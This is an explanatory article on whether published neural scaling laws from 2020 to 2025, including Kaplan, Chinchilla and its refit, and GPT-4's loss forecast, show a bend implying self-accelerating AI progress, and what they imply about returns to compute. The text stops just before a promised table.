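# Do AI scaling laws from 2020 to 2025 show an inflection point that suggests self-accelerating progress?

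## What would self-accelerating progress look like on a graph?

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's error to the model's size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Researchers obtain one by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) did this systematically for language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and later groups repeated and revised the work.

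AI progress is self-accelerating when AI systems take over more of the work that improves AI, progress speeds up, and the better systems that result take over still more of the work. A takeoff is a period in which this process makes progress much faster than its earlier trend. If self-acceleration began between 2020 and 2025, measurements from those years may show it. Whether scaling laws could show it depends on what the axes of the graph measure.

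### Loss, compute and power laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss measures its error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text, so a lower loss is better. Kaplan and colleagues use natural logarithms, so a loss of 2.64 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 7%.

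Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in FLOP. A standard model needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law in each of these quantities. For compute C, a power law has the form A/C^a. The coefficient A sets how high the curve sits, and the exponent a sets how fast the loss falls. Their exponent for parameters is 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, whether the model was small or large to begin with. Their exponent for compute is 0.05, and their formula gives these values:

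| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Logarithm of compute (base 10) | Logarithm of loss (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.18 | 16 | 0.62 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.32 | 18 | 0.52 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.64 | 20 | 0.42 |

On ordinary axes, these points lie on a flattening curve. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.86, and the second lowers it by only 0.68. On log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, the three points lie on a straight line because each hundredfold increase adds 2 to the logarithm of compute and subtracts 0.1 from the logarithm of loss. The line's slope is −0.05, which is the exponent with a minus sign. A straight line on log-log axes can therefore represent steeply diminishing returns.

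Many later formulas add an irreducible loss, a floor that remains at any scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, shows that in these formulas the reducible loss, the part above the floor, follows the straight line. The total loss levels off as it nears the floor.

### Inflection points and the choice of axes

In calculus, an inflection point is where a curve switches from bending upward to bending downward, or the reverse. An S-shaped growth curve has one in the middle, where growth is fastest. People who discuss AI usually mean nearly the opposite, a date after which a rising line gets steeper. An exponential curve has no inflection point in the strict sense, because it bends upward along its whole length. A straight line that changes to a steeper one has none either, and the date of that change is usually called a breakpoint.

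*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, notes that physical and economic limits usually slow runaway growth and turn it into an S-curve. The inflection point of that curve, in the strict sense, would mark where the acceleration ends.

Exponential growth is also easy to misread on a linear scale. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, with about half of that rise in the tenth year. On a linear scale, it seems nearly flat for seven or eight years and then appears to shoot up. The growth rate did not change in year eight, and a plot of only the first five years would put the apparent takeoff at year four. If the quantity is plotted on a logarithmic axis and time on a linear one, the same data form a straight line. An upward bend on that second graph means that the percentage growth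 rate is rising.

Capability, unlike compute, has no natural unit, so whether it "accelerated" depends on the scale chosen to measure it. Two common measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and the time horizon from the evaluation nonprofit METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fits trends to the logarithm of the time horizon, because that puts progress on a roughly linear scale, and to the ECI without transforming it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as the exponential of the ECI, so a straight line on Epoch AI's ECI graph is exponential growth in capability under that definition.

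### Why a scaling law cannot show acceleration by itself

A scaling law compares models that differ in scale but share a method. Zhao describes it as a regularity within one controlled family of experiments, useful while the architecture, data mixture, optimizer and evaluation stay comparable across runs. Kaplan and colleagues varied their models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Their graph has no time axis. A point further to the right is a bigger run, not necessarily a later one, and with enough hardware a laboratory could train every model on the graph in the same month. If AI systems were already speeding up research, the result would be new methods, and the curve for the old method would not move.

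Suppose researchers publish a better training method every year, and reaching a fixed loss takes 1,000 units of compute with the first method, 500 with the second, 250 with the third and 125 with the fourth. Each method has its own scaling law, which could be a straight line on log-log axes, to the left of the previous method's line. If the methods instead needed 1,000, 500, 125 and 16 units, the yearly saving would grow from a factor of two to four to about eight. Progress would be accelerating sharply, but each scaling law could still be a straight line with the same slope. The acceleration would appear only in the widening gaps between the lines, and readers would need to know when each method was published to see it.

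Those gaps measure algorithmic efficiency, or how much less training compute it takes to reach a given performance than it did at an earlier date. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. On a graph against calendar time, self-acceleration would appear as a rise in that yearly factor or as capability improving faster each year.

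### The feedback loop, link by link

Scaling laws are still relevant because they describe one part of the loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, researchers and experiments produce better training methods, which raise algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. For example, if a laboratory uses four times the compute and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold. More effective compute yields more capable models, which then do research that leads to better training methods.

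*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) adds a calendar-time term to a scaling law to measure how efficiency changes over time. In its preferred fit, better methods alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Because this fit uses a single doubling time for the whole period, it cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

| Link | Published evidence | Time axis? |
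|---|---|---|
| Research work and experiments → algorithmic efficiency | Efficiency trends, as in *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Yes |
| Efficiency × training compute → effective compute | A multiplication, with estimates of the compute in past training runs | Yes |
| Effective compute → capability | Scaling laws; comparisons of ECI scores with training compute | No |
| Capability → research work | Surveys and experiments on how much AI helps researchers | Sometimes |
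| Output of the whole chain | ECI and time horizon by release date | Yes |

Cunningham and colleagues consider the third link, which scaling-law studies estimate, the best measured. They consider the return path from capability to research work the hardest to measure, and self-acceleration would have to begin there. Published scaling laws, even if known exactly, don't measure how much research AI systems are doing.

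*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many measured efficiency gains depend on the scale of the training run. Compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so gains that come from larger runs look like steady research progress when plotted over time. If the paper is right, a burst of spending could bend the efficiency curve upward without any contribution from AI researchers.

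A second feedback loop runs through money. More capable models earn more revenue or attract more investment, which pays for more compute, which produces more capable models. This would speed up progress even if no AI system ever did research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) excludes this loop by defining a software-driven explosion as acceleration that sustains itself while compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Both grew in these years. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. An upward bend in a time trend could therefore reflect either self-acceleration or a faster rise in spending or hiring.

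### Jumps, steeper trends and superexponential growth

A time trend can rise above a steady exponential in several ways. A level shift is a one-off jump, after which the old growth rate may resume. A change of slope is a lasting change to a higher, constant growth rate. In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. The table shows yearly growth factors over six years for an invented quantity that would otherwise double every year.

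| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64-fold |
| Level shift | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 256-fold |
| Change of slope | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 512-fold |
| Superexponential | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 945-fold |

A self-sustaining feedback loop would produce superexponential growth. In ordinary exponential growth, the yearly increase is a fixed percentage of the current level. With strong feedback, that percentage also rises with the level, because better AI systems are better researchers. If the percentage is proportional to the level, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, such as twelve months, then six, then three. These doubling times add up to 24 months, at which point the formula gives an infinite value. Mathematicians call this extreme case hyperbolic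 growth, and no physical system could follow it to the end.

A feedback loop can also operate without producing an upward bend. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and the growth rate rises only if feedback outweighs that effect. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three regimes, all with compute and human labor held constant. The growth rate falls over time if feedback is weak, stays constant if feedback exactly offsets the rising difficulty, and rises if feedback is strong. AI systems could do a good deal of useful research in the weak-feedback regime while progress slowed.

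Weak or narrow feedback may produce only a level shift, a one-time gain. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels run at 50% of their maximum efficiency, an AI system that optimizes them perfectly doubles their efficiency, after which they can't be improved further. They call this a growth spurt. Tadepalli's definition also excludes temporary increases, because it requires the growth rate to keep rising as the technology improves.

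A change of slope is harder to interpret, because a new training technique or faster growth in budgets can cause one. The best-documented case is from 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top ECI score began rising 90% faster that year, roughly when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Epoch AI's later analysis found that a jump combined with a steeper line best described three of its four capability measures, so two of the patterns can occur together. For any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well. A few years of data are not enough to distinguish a one-time change of slope from early superexponential growth, although the two imply very different futures.

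Self-accelerating progress may also take time to show up on a graph. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a delay between an improvement in AI capability and the resulting rise in research productivity. During that delay, researchers have to evaluate the AI's contributions, train a successor and put it to work. If the delay were a year, a loop that began in mid-2025 would have no visible effect on a graph that ended that December.

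## What did the published scaling laws find, and do their curves bend?

The main studies of scaling laws concern pretraining loss, which is the loss a model reaches in its initial training on a large body of text. None of them reports that loss starts to fall faster at large scale. Several report bends toward slower gains, and some of those come from how the researchers counted compute or fitted the curve. A bend toward faster gains would not by itself show that AI progress sped up over time. But if compute budgets grew steadily, progress would speed up once laboratories passed the bend, even if no AI system did any research.

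### The fits from 2020 to 2023

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate power law for each resource, in runs where the other resources were not the limit:

- **Parameters (N):** L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- **Training tokens (D):** L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- **Compute (C):** L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Compute is measured in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and the compute trend covered eight orders of magnitude. At the top of these ranges, the researchers saw no departure from a straight line on log-log axes.

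Kaplan and colleagues knew that their straight trend lines had to bend eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly and the loss must level off above zero. Their formulas also contradicted each other at large scale. According to their fits, the most efficient way to spend more compute (C) was to enlarge the model quickly and the dataset slowly, with data growing roughly as C^0.26. A loss limited by that much data would fall only as about C^−0.03, but the compute law has it falling as C^−0.05, so the compute law eventually gives a lower loss than the data could support. The two lines cross near 10⁴ petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, at a loss of about 1.7, though the position of the crossing was uncertain by a factor of ten either way. Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail at or before that point, and they suggested that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the unpredictability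 of text itself. At 10²⁵ FLOP, their compute formula gives a loss of 1.48, which is below that estimate.

Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the work to images, video, image-text pairs and mathematics problems. They added a constant to the formula:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^a

Here x is parameters, data or compute, and L∞ is the irreducible loss, which they interpret as the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect model. The reducible loss then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For 32 by 32 pixel images, they found an L∞ of 2.21 and a compute exponent of 0.10. For video, L∞ was 0.95 and the exponent was 0.14.

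"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" reported no measurable floor for language. Even results from GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, gave no meaningful estimate of the entropy of text, so the language curve remained a pure power law, with an exponent of 0.048. The floor exists but was too far away to measure.

The best-known scaling law came from DeepMind two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They put parameters and data into one formula:

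L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. First, they found the lowest loss at each compute level across all their training curves. Second, they trained models of many sizes at nine fixed budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and looked for the best size at each. Third, they calculated the optimum from the formula. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

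To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and outperformed it on a large range of tasks. The formula is now usually called the Chinchilla scaling law.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most demanding test of a scaling law in these years. Early in GPT-4's training, OpenAI fitted a curve relating loss to compute, L(C) = aC^b + c, to smaller models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The curve gave a highly accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss on a private body of code that was not in the training data. A sharp bend in either direction over those four orders of magnitude would have made the prediction wrong. OpenAI did not publish the constants, so outsiders cannot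 extend the curve.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The two groups gave very different advice on how to use more compute. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the training steps as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for all their models. Loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than the final loss of a run whose schedule ends at that point, so short runs on little data looked worse than they were.

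In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) tested the explanations by reproducing Kaplan's setup and then changing one thing at a time. They started from an exponent of 0.88 for model size, which is Kaplan's figure before an adjustment for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

| Setup | Exponent of optimal model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | About 0.88 |
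| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.70 |
| Also correcting the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also tuning the optimizer | 0.52 |

The biggest single change came from how compute was counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. This layer is a small share of a large model, but it can be larger than the rest of a small one. With Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with six layers and a width of 512 has about 19 million parameters in its main body and 26 million in its last layer. Leaving out the last layer greatly understates the compute that small models use and only slightly understates it for large models, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

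Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model a warmup of about 1.57 billion tokens. A model with 50 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would see only one billion tokens and never finish warming up. The long warmup also distorted the small runs more than the large ones.

Porian and colleagues reached 0.52 without any learning-rate decay, which counts against Hoffmann's explanation. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) add evidence that the method of counting parameters matters most. They trained two-layer transformers. When they counted the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, model size and data grew at nearly equal rates, as Hoffmann found. When they excluded those parameters, the exponent for model size was 0.74, close to Kaplan's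 0.73. They got both results without changing the learning-rate schedule, although they note that it may matter more in deeper models.

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the gap between the two laws. It treats learning as gradually mastering patterns, from the most common to the rarest. In its model, parameters, data and optimization each limit how far training can get toward the rarest patterns, and the tightest limit sets the loss. The paper derives both laws as solutions to one problem under different limits. The mathematics may be right, but the experiments give little reason to think that the two groups' runs were under different limits. Most of the gap disappears when both groups count the same parameters and tune their runs equally well.

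### The error in the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method, the formula, also contained a mistake. Its constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the Hoffmann paper's formula without access to the original data. They recovered 245 training runs from a graph in the paper by reading each point's position from the image file and converting its color into a loss, accurate to about 0.01. Before fitting, they dropped five outliers that had unusually high losses and very few tokens for their model size.

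| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible loss) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| a (parameters) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| b (data) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the first two methods. It therefore supports the equal-growth rule, but it changes the constants that many later papers had copied.

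The original study's narrow confidence intervals were an even clearer sign of a problem. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for optimal model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the original study probably had fewer than 500. Their own interval was about 50 times as wide.

A lead author on the original paper later explained the cause. The team had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of adding it up, which made the values so small that the fitting program stopped before it found the best constants. It also stopped early each time the team refitted the formula to resampled data to measure its uncertainty, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and looked extremely precise. Rounding added to the error, because the published paper gives b as 0.28 instead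 of 0.2849, which raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

These errors hardly matter inside the range of the experiments. At 10²¹ FLOP, with compute divided optimally, the original constants give a loss of 2.30 and the refit gives 2.31. At 10²⁵ FLOP, beyond that range, they give 1.84 and 1.91. This gap of 0.07 between two fits to the same experiments is nearly as large as the 0.09 of reducible loss that remains in the refit at that scale. A slight bend there would be indistinguishable from an error in the constants.

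### How a floor bends the line

With the refitted constants, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute with exponent ab/(a + b) = 0.178 when model size and data both grow optimally. On a log-log plot, the slope of the total loss is that exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. That share shrinks as compute grows, so the line flattens as the loss approaches its floor.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Slope of total loss on log-log axes |
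|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.11 | 2.93 | −0.068 |
| 10²¹ | 0.49 | 2.31 | −0.038 |
| 10²³ | 0.21 | 2.03 | −0.019 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.09 | 1.91 | −0.009 |

Over the first hundredfold increase in compute, the average slope is −0.052, almost exactly what Kaplan and colleagues found with a straight line. A straight line and a curve with a floor can look much the same over a limited range, and they separate only at larger scales, where the curve flattens. The reducible loss, which is the part that training can remove, still falls by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in compute, so the flattening doesn't mean that training has become less effective at reducing it.

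Barkeshli and colleagues fitted loss against model size, with and without a floor, for six models from Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the average squared error almost ten times as large. They conclude that a correct plot of total loss should curve, and that the familiar straight lines come from leaving the floor out.

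They also question the Chinchilla formula's use of a single data exponent for models of every size. When they fitted each model size in the Chinchilla data separately, the data exponent varied between about 0.3 and 0.6. A small neural network that learned the loss surface without the formula had roughly half the formula's error on held-out runs. This more flexible fit could have shown a bend that the formula would miss, but its overall trend was similar. The reducible loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.16, close to the formula's 0.178.

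Researchers still do not know exactly where the floor for language is, and it varies with the text and with how much context the model has. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text in its setting. The lowest loss among the models it compared was 0.638, achieved by Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If the estimate is right, only about 7% of that model's loss was still reducible. The study also repeats its calculations with the floor raised almost to 0.638, which gives a fair idea of how uncertain such estimates are.

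Evidence from image models suggests that models can keep getting more useful with size even as their loss curve flattens. Henighan and colleagues took image models whose loss was already close to its floor and fine-tuned them to classify pictures. Classification kept improving with model size along its own power law, with no sign of the bend in the original loss. They suggest that the last small part of the reducible loss may contain much of the meaning in the data.

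### A power law in two parts

Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, report a bend that seems to go beyond the effect of a floor. Their main subject is a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. To compare optimizers, they trained models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

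L(C) = a + b/C^c + e/C^f

The formula combines a floor with a steep term that fades quickly and a gradual term that lasts. The paper summarizes the result as an exponent of about 0.115 at small scale and about 0.032 at large scale. If these figures are right, the gains from compute slow to less than a third of their earlier rate, as measured by the exponent.

The exact numbers depend heavily on whether the compute count includes embedding parameters. For AdamW, the standard optimizer, the two exponents are 0.211 and 0.030 with embedding parameters and 0.125 and 0.034 without them. In the fit with embedding parameters, the steep and gradual terms contribute about equally to the fall in loss at 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the gradual term contributes about 70% at 200 times that compute.

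How well a single power law with a floor fits also depends on whether embeddings are counted. With them, it explains 99.71% of the variation in the AdamW losses, and the two-part law explains 99.996%. Without them, both explain about 99.98%, so the second power-law term brings no improvement. Embeddings take up a larger share of compute in small models, and Ferbach and colleagues note that counting them makes the curve look steeper at small scale. At least part of this bend therefore comes from how embeddings are counted, which also separated Kaplan's results from Hoffmann's.

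Here too, the fitted exponent depends on the assumed floor. When Ferbach and colleagues fitted a single power law to the AdamW runs and limited the floor to low values, the exponent was 0.048. When they let the floor rise to about 1.05, the exponent was 0.074, which is 54% higher. Both fits use the same training runs, and nobody has observed the floor itself.

Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed some curvature in 2022. When they fitted straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their best losses at each compute level, the lines differed, so small models gave different forecasts from large ones. They left this to future work, and suggested that the best models at large compute budgets might be even smaller than their rule implied.

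### Formulas that cannot show an acceleration

Most of these formulas cannot represent loss starting to fall faster, so the fits are weak evidence that it never does. A single power law is straight on log-log axes. A sum of a constant and any number of falling power laws can only get flatter as compute grows, because the steepest terms fade first and the flattest remain. This covers Henighan's formula, Ferbach's two-part formula, the curve OpenAI used for GPT-4 and the Chinchilla formula with compute divided optimally. If the real curve became steeper at some scale, the best fit would still be straight or flattening. The change would show up only as a pattern in the errors, with the largest models doing better than the formula predicts.

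Caballero and colleagues designed a formula without this restriction. Their broken neural scaling law, from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), joins several power laws smoothly, end to end. With one break, it is:

L(x) = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The part of the loss above the floor a falls with exponent c₀ well below the breakpoint d and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well above it. The constant f sets how sharp the break is. Gains slow after the break if c₁ is negative and speed up if it is positive. Each further break adds another factor of the same kind.

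Caballero and colleagues found that a few breaks are usually enough and that the formula extrapolates accurately. But with enough segments the formula can match any smooth curve, so a good fit with several breaks is weak evidence that the breaks are real. More importantly, no formula can reveal a break beyond the largest run it was fitted to. If the slope changes at 10²⁴ FLOP, experiments that end at 10²¹ FLOP contain no information about it.

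### Bends toward faster gains

Some curves do bend toward faster gains. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that many scaling curves start almost flat, near the performance of an untrained model, and only gradually begin to follow a power law. Simple power laws cannot fit this shape, which has a true inflection point. The change from flat to falling is an acceleration in the plain sense, because each multiplication of scale brings more improvement than the last.

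The curve bends at the bottom because a model that is too small, or has seen too little data, performs close to random guessing, and extra resources do little until it has learned something useful. Kaplan and colleagues' language models were already on the straight part of the curve at a tiny fraction of today's scale, so this bend can't explain a speed-up in frontier models between 2020 and 2025. A new task may still have its own flat region that only large models get past, and Caballero and colleagues' formula allows for a flat stretch of random guessing.

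Another exception is double descent, seen in some experiments, where error falls as a model grows, then rises for a while, then falls again. The second fall is a bend toward faster gains, which neither a single power law nor a sum of falling power laws can fit. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation* tests its method on such curves. Other researchers had reported a related transition when model size reaches dataset size, but Kaplan and colleagues did not see it in their language models.

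Kaplan's compute curve has one irregularity, a visible lump at about 10⁻⁵ petaflop-days (9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP), where the models change from one layer to two. The fit excludes the one-layer models. A change of architecture can evidently disturb a scaling curve, but this one occurred at less than a billionth of the compute later used to train GPT-4.

None of these examples is a lasting bend toward faster gains in the pretraining loss of large language models. Because the formulas have limits, the better evidence against such a bend is that forecasts such as OpenAI's for GPT-4 succeeded. If the curve had steepened, GPT-4's loss would have been lower than predicted.

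### Exponents across studies, and how far the evidence reaches

If the return to compute had improved over these years, later studies might have found larger exponents. Ferbach and colleagues collected exponents from the literature, in some cases by reading points off published graphs. The table shows a selection, including exponents from the 2020 report on GPT-3, a 2024 study by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and two studies from 2025, one by Charles and colleagues on training spread across many sites and one by Dey and colleagues on setting a model's initial parameters.

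| Study | Exponent without a floor | Exponent with a floor | Largest run (FLOP, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.050 | – | 2 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 report, 2020 | 0.048 | – | 3 × 10²³ |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 3 × 10²¹ |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023 | 0.067 | 0.120 | More than 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | 0.048 | – | 4.5 × 10²³ |
| Porian and colleagues, 2024 | 0.050 | – | 10²⁰ |
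| Charles and colleagues, 2025 | 0.048 | – | 10²³ |
| Dey and colleagues, 2025 | 0.051–0.056 | – | 10²¹ |
| Ferbach and colleagues, 2026 | 0.043–0.048 | 0.065–0.074 | 10²¹ |

Apart from GPT-4, every value in the column without a floor lies between 0.043 and 0.056, with no steady rise over time. The highest of these, 0.056, comes from the way of setting initial parameters that Dey and colleagues proposed in 2025, and the 2026 values are no higher than those from 2020. The exponents with a floor are larger because they describe only the reducible loss. Hoffmann's data give about 0.05 when fitted in Kaplan's way, so the gap between Kaplan's 0.050 and Hoffmann's 0.154 does not mean that the return to compute tripled in two years. Training methods can improve while the exponent stays stable, as a later section explains.

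GPT-4's exponent of 0.067 stands out. Ferbach and colleagues obtained it from OpenAI's graph, but a pure power law fits those points poorly, explaining 96% of the variation. Adding a floor on the loss makes the fit nearly perfect and gives an exponent of 0.120, which is lower than Hoffmann's. OpenAI also measured this loss on computer code, while the other studies mostly used web text, and Henighan and colleagues found that exponents differ considerably between kinds of data. This one number is therefore weak evidence that progress was starting to accelerate.

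The last column shows how far the formulas must be extrapolated. It gives only a lower bound for GPT-4, but outside estimates put that model's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thousands of times the largest runs in Kaplan's and Hoffmann's fits. If the largest runs kept growing about fourfold a year after GPT-4's release in 2023, they would be about 64 times as large by 2026, or on the order of 10²⁷ FLOP. That is some 300,000 times the top of Hoffmann's range and 2,000 to 3,000 times the scale of the GPT-3 and DeepSeek results. Individual frontier models may use much less, but even 10²⁶ FLOP is about 30,000 times the top of Hoffmann's range.

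Current models have also moved away from the fitted range in their ratio of data to parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more data than that because it costs less to run. The Chinchilla formula can still predict the loss of such a model, but the prediction relies on the data term, whose coefficient B has a standard error of more than half its value.

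The public evidence for a smooth curve is therefore strong up to about 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 extends that evidence to roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only for one developer's training method. Beyond that, AI companies' private records could show a bend in either direction without contradicting any published fit.

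## What do those fits imply about the returns to more compute and data?

Under the Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible loss takes roughly 50 times as much training compute. Developers have raised training compute four- to fivefold a year, which is fast enough to halve the reducible loss about every two and a half years. Steady growth in compute therefore produces steady progress on this measure, and a change in that growth changes the rate of progress even if no AI system does any research. Capability can improve much faster than loss, and it also depends on reinforcement learning and data quality.

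### How much compute it takes to halve the loss

The formula is L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, and training compute C is about 6ND. On a fixed budget, doubling the parameters (N) means halving the tokens (D). Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the condition for the best split:

a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the parameter exponent a at 0.3478 and the data exponent b at 0.3658. Because the exponents are so close, the data penalty is 95% of the parameter penalty at the best split of compute between parameters and data.

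That ratio stays the same at every budget, so halving the reducible loss means halving both terms. This takes 2^(1/a) ≈ 7.3 times as many parameters and 2^(1/b) ≈ 6.7 times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of parameters and tokens, so it has to grow about 49-fold.

More generally, dividing the reducible loss by k takes k^(1/a + 1/b) times the compute, so the reducible loss falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)), where C is compute. With the refitted constants, ab/(a+b) is 0.178, about half of a or b, because extra compute must be split between a larger model and more data. The standard errors of a and b are both 0.02. Halving the reducible loss would take about 40 times the compute if both were one standard error higher, and about 60 times if both were one standard error lower.

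| Fit | Exponent for compute | Quantity halved | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | Reducible loss | 49 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.155 | Reducible loss | 88 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | Total loss | About 1,050,000 times |

The original Chinchilla constants imply that halving the reducible loss takes more compute than the refit does, mainly because of the data exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that exponent, b, at 0.2849, so halving the data term takes 11.4 times as many tokens. The compute exponent that follows from their fit is only 13% lower than the refit's, but it almost doubles the compute needed to halve the reducible loss.

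The millionfold figure is the increase in compute needed to halve the whole loss, including the part that no amount of training can remove, because Kaplan and colleagues had no floor in their formula. In the refit, a compute-optimal run of 10¹⁹ FLOP has a loss of 2.93. Half of that is 1.47, which is below the floor of 1.82, so no amount of compute would be enough. Kaplan's formula gives a finite answer only by extending the straight line far beyond the range in which the two laws nearly agree.

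### From compute to calendar time

Forecasting loss over time from a scaling law requires a growth rate for compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and other estimates are slightly lower. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the reducible loss falls by about 23.5% a year and halves every 2.6 years. If compute grows fivefold a year, the reducible loss falls by 25% a year.

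The table below shows the reducible loss under three spending plans, each starting from a run of 10²¹ FLOP. All three plans keep training methods fixed and exclude any contribution by AI systems to research.

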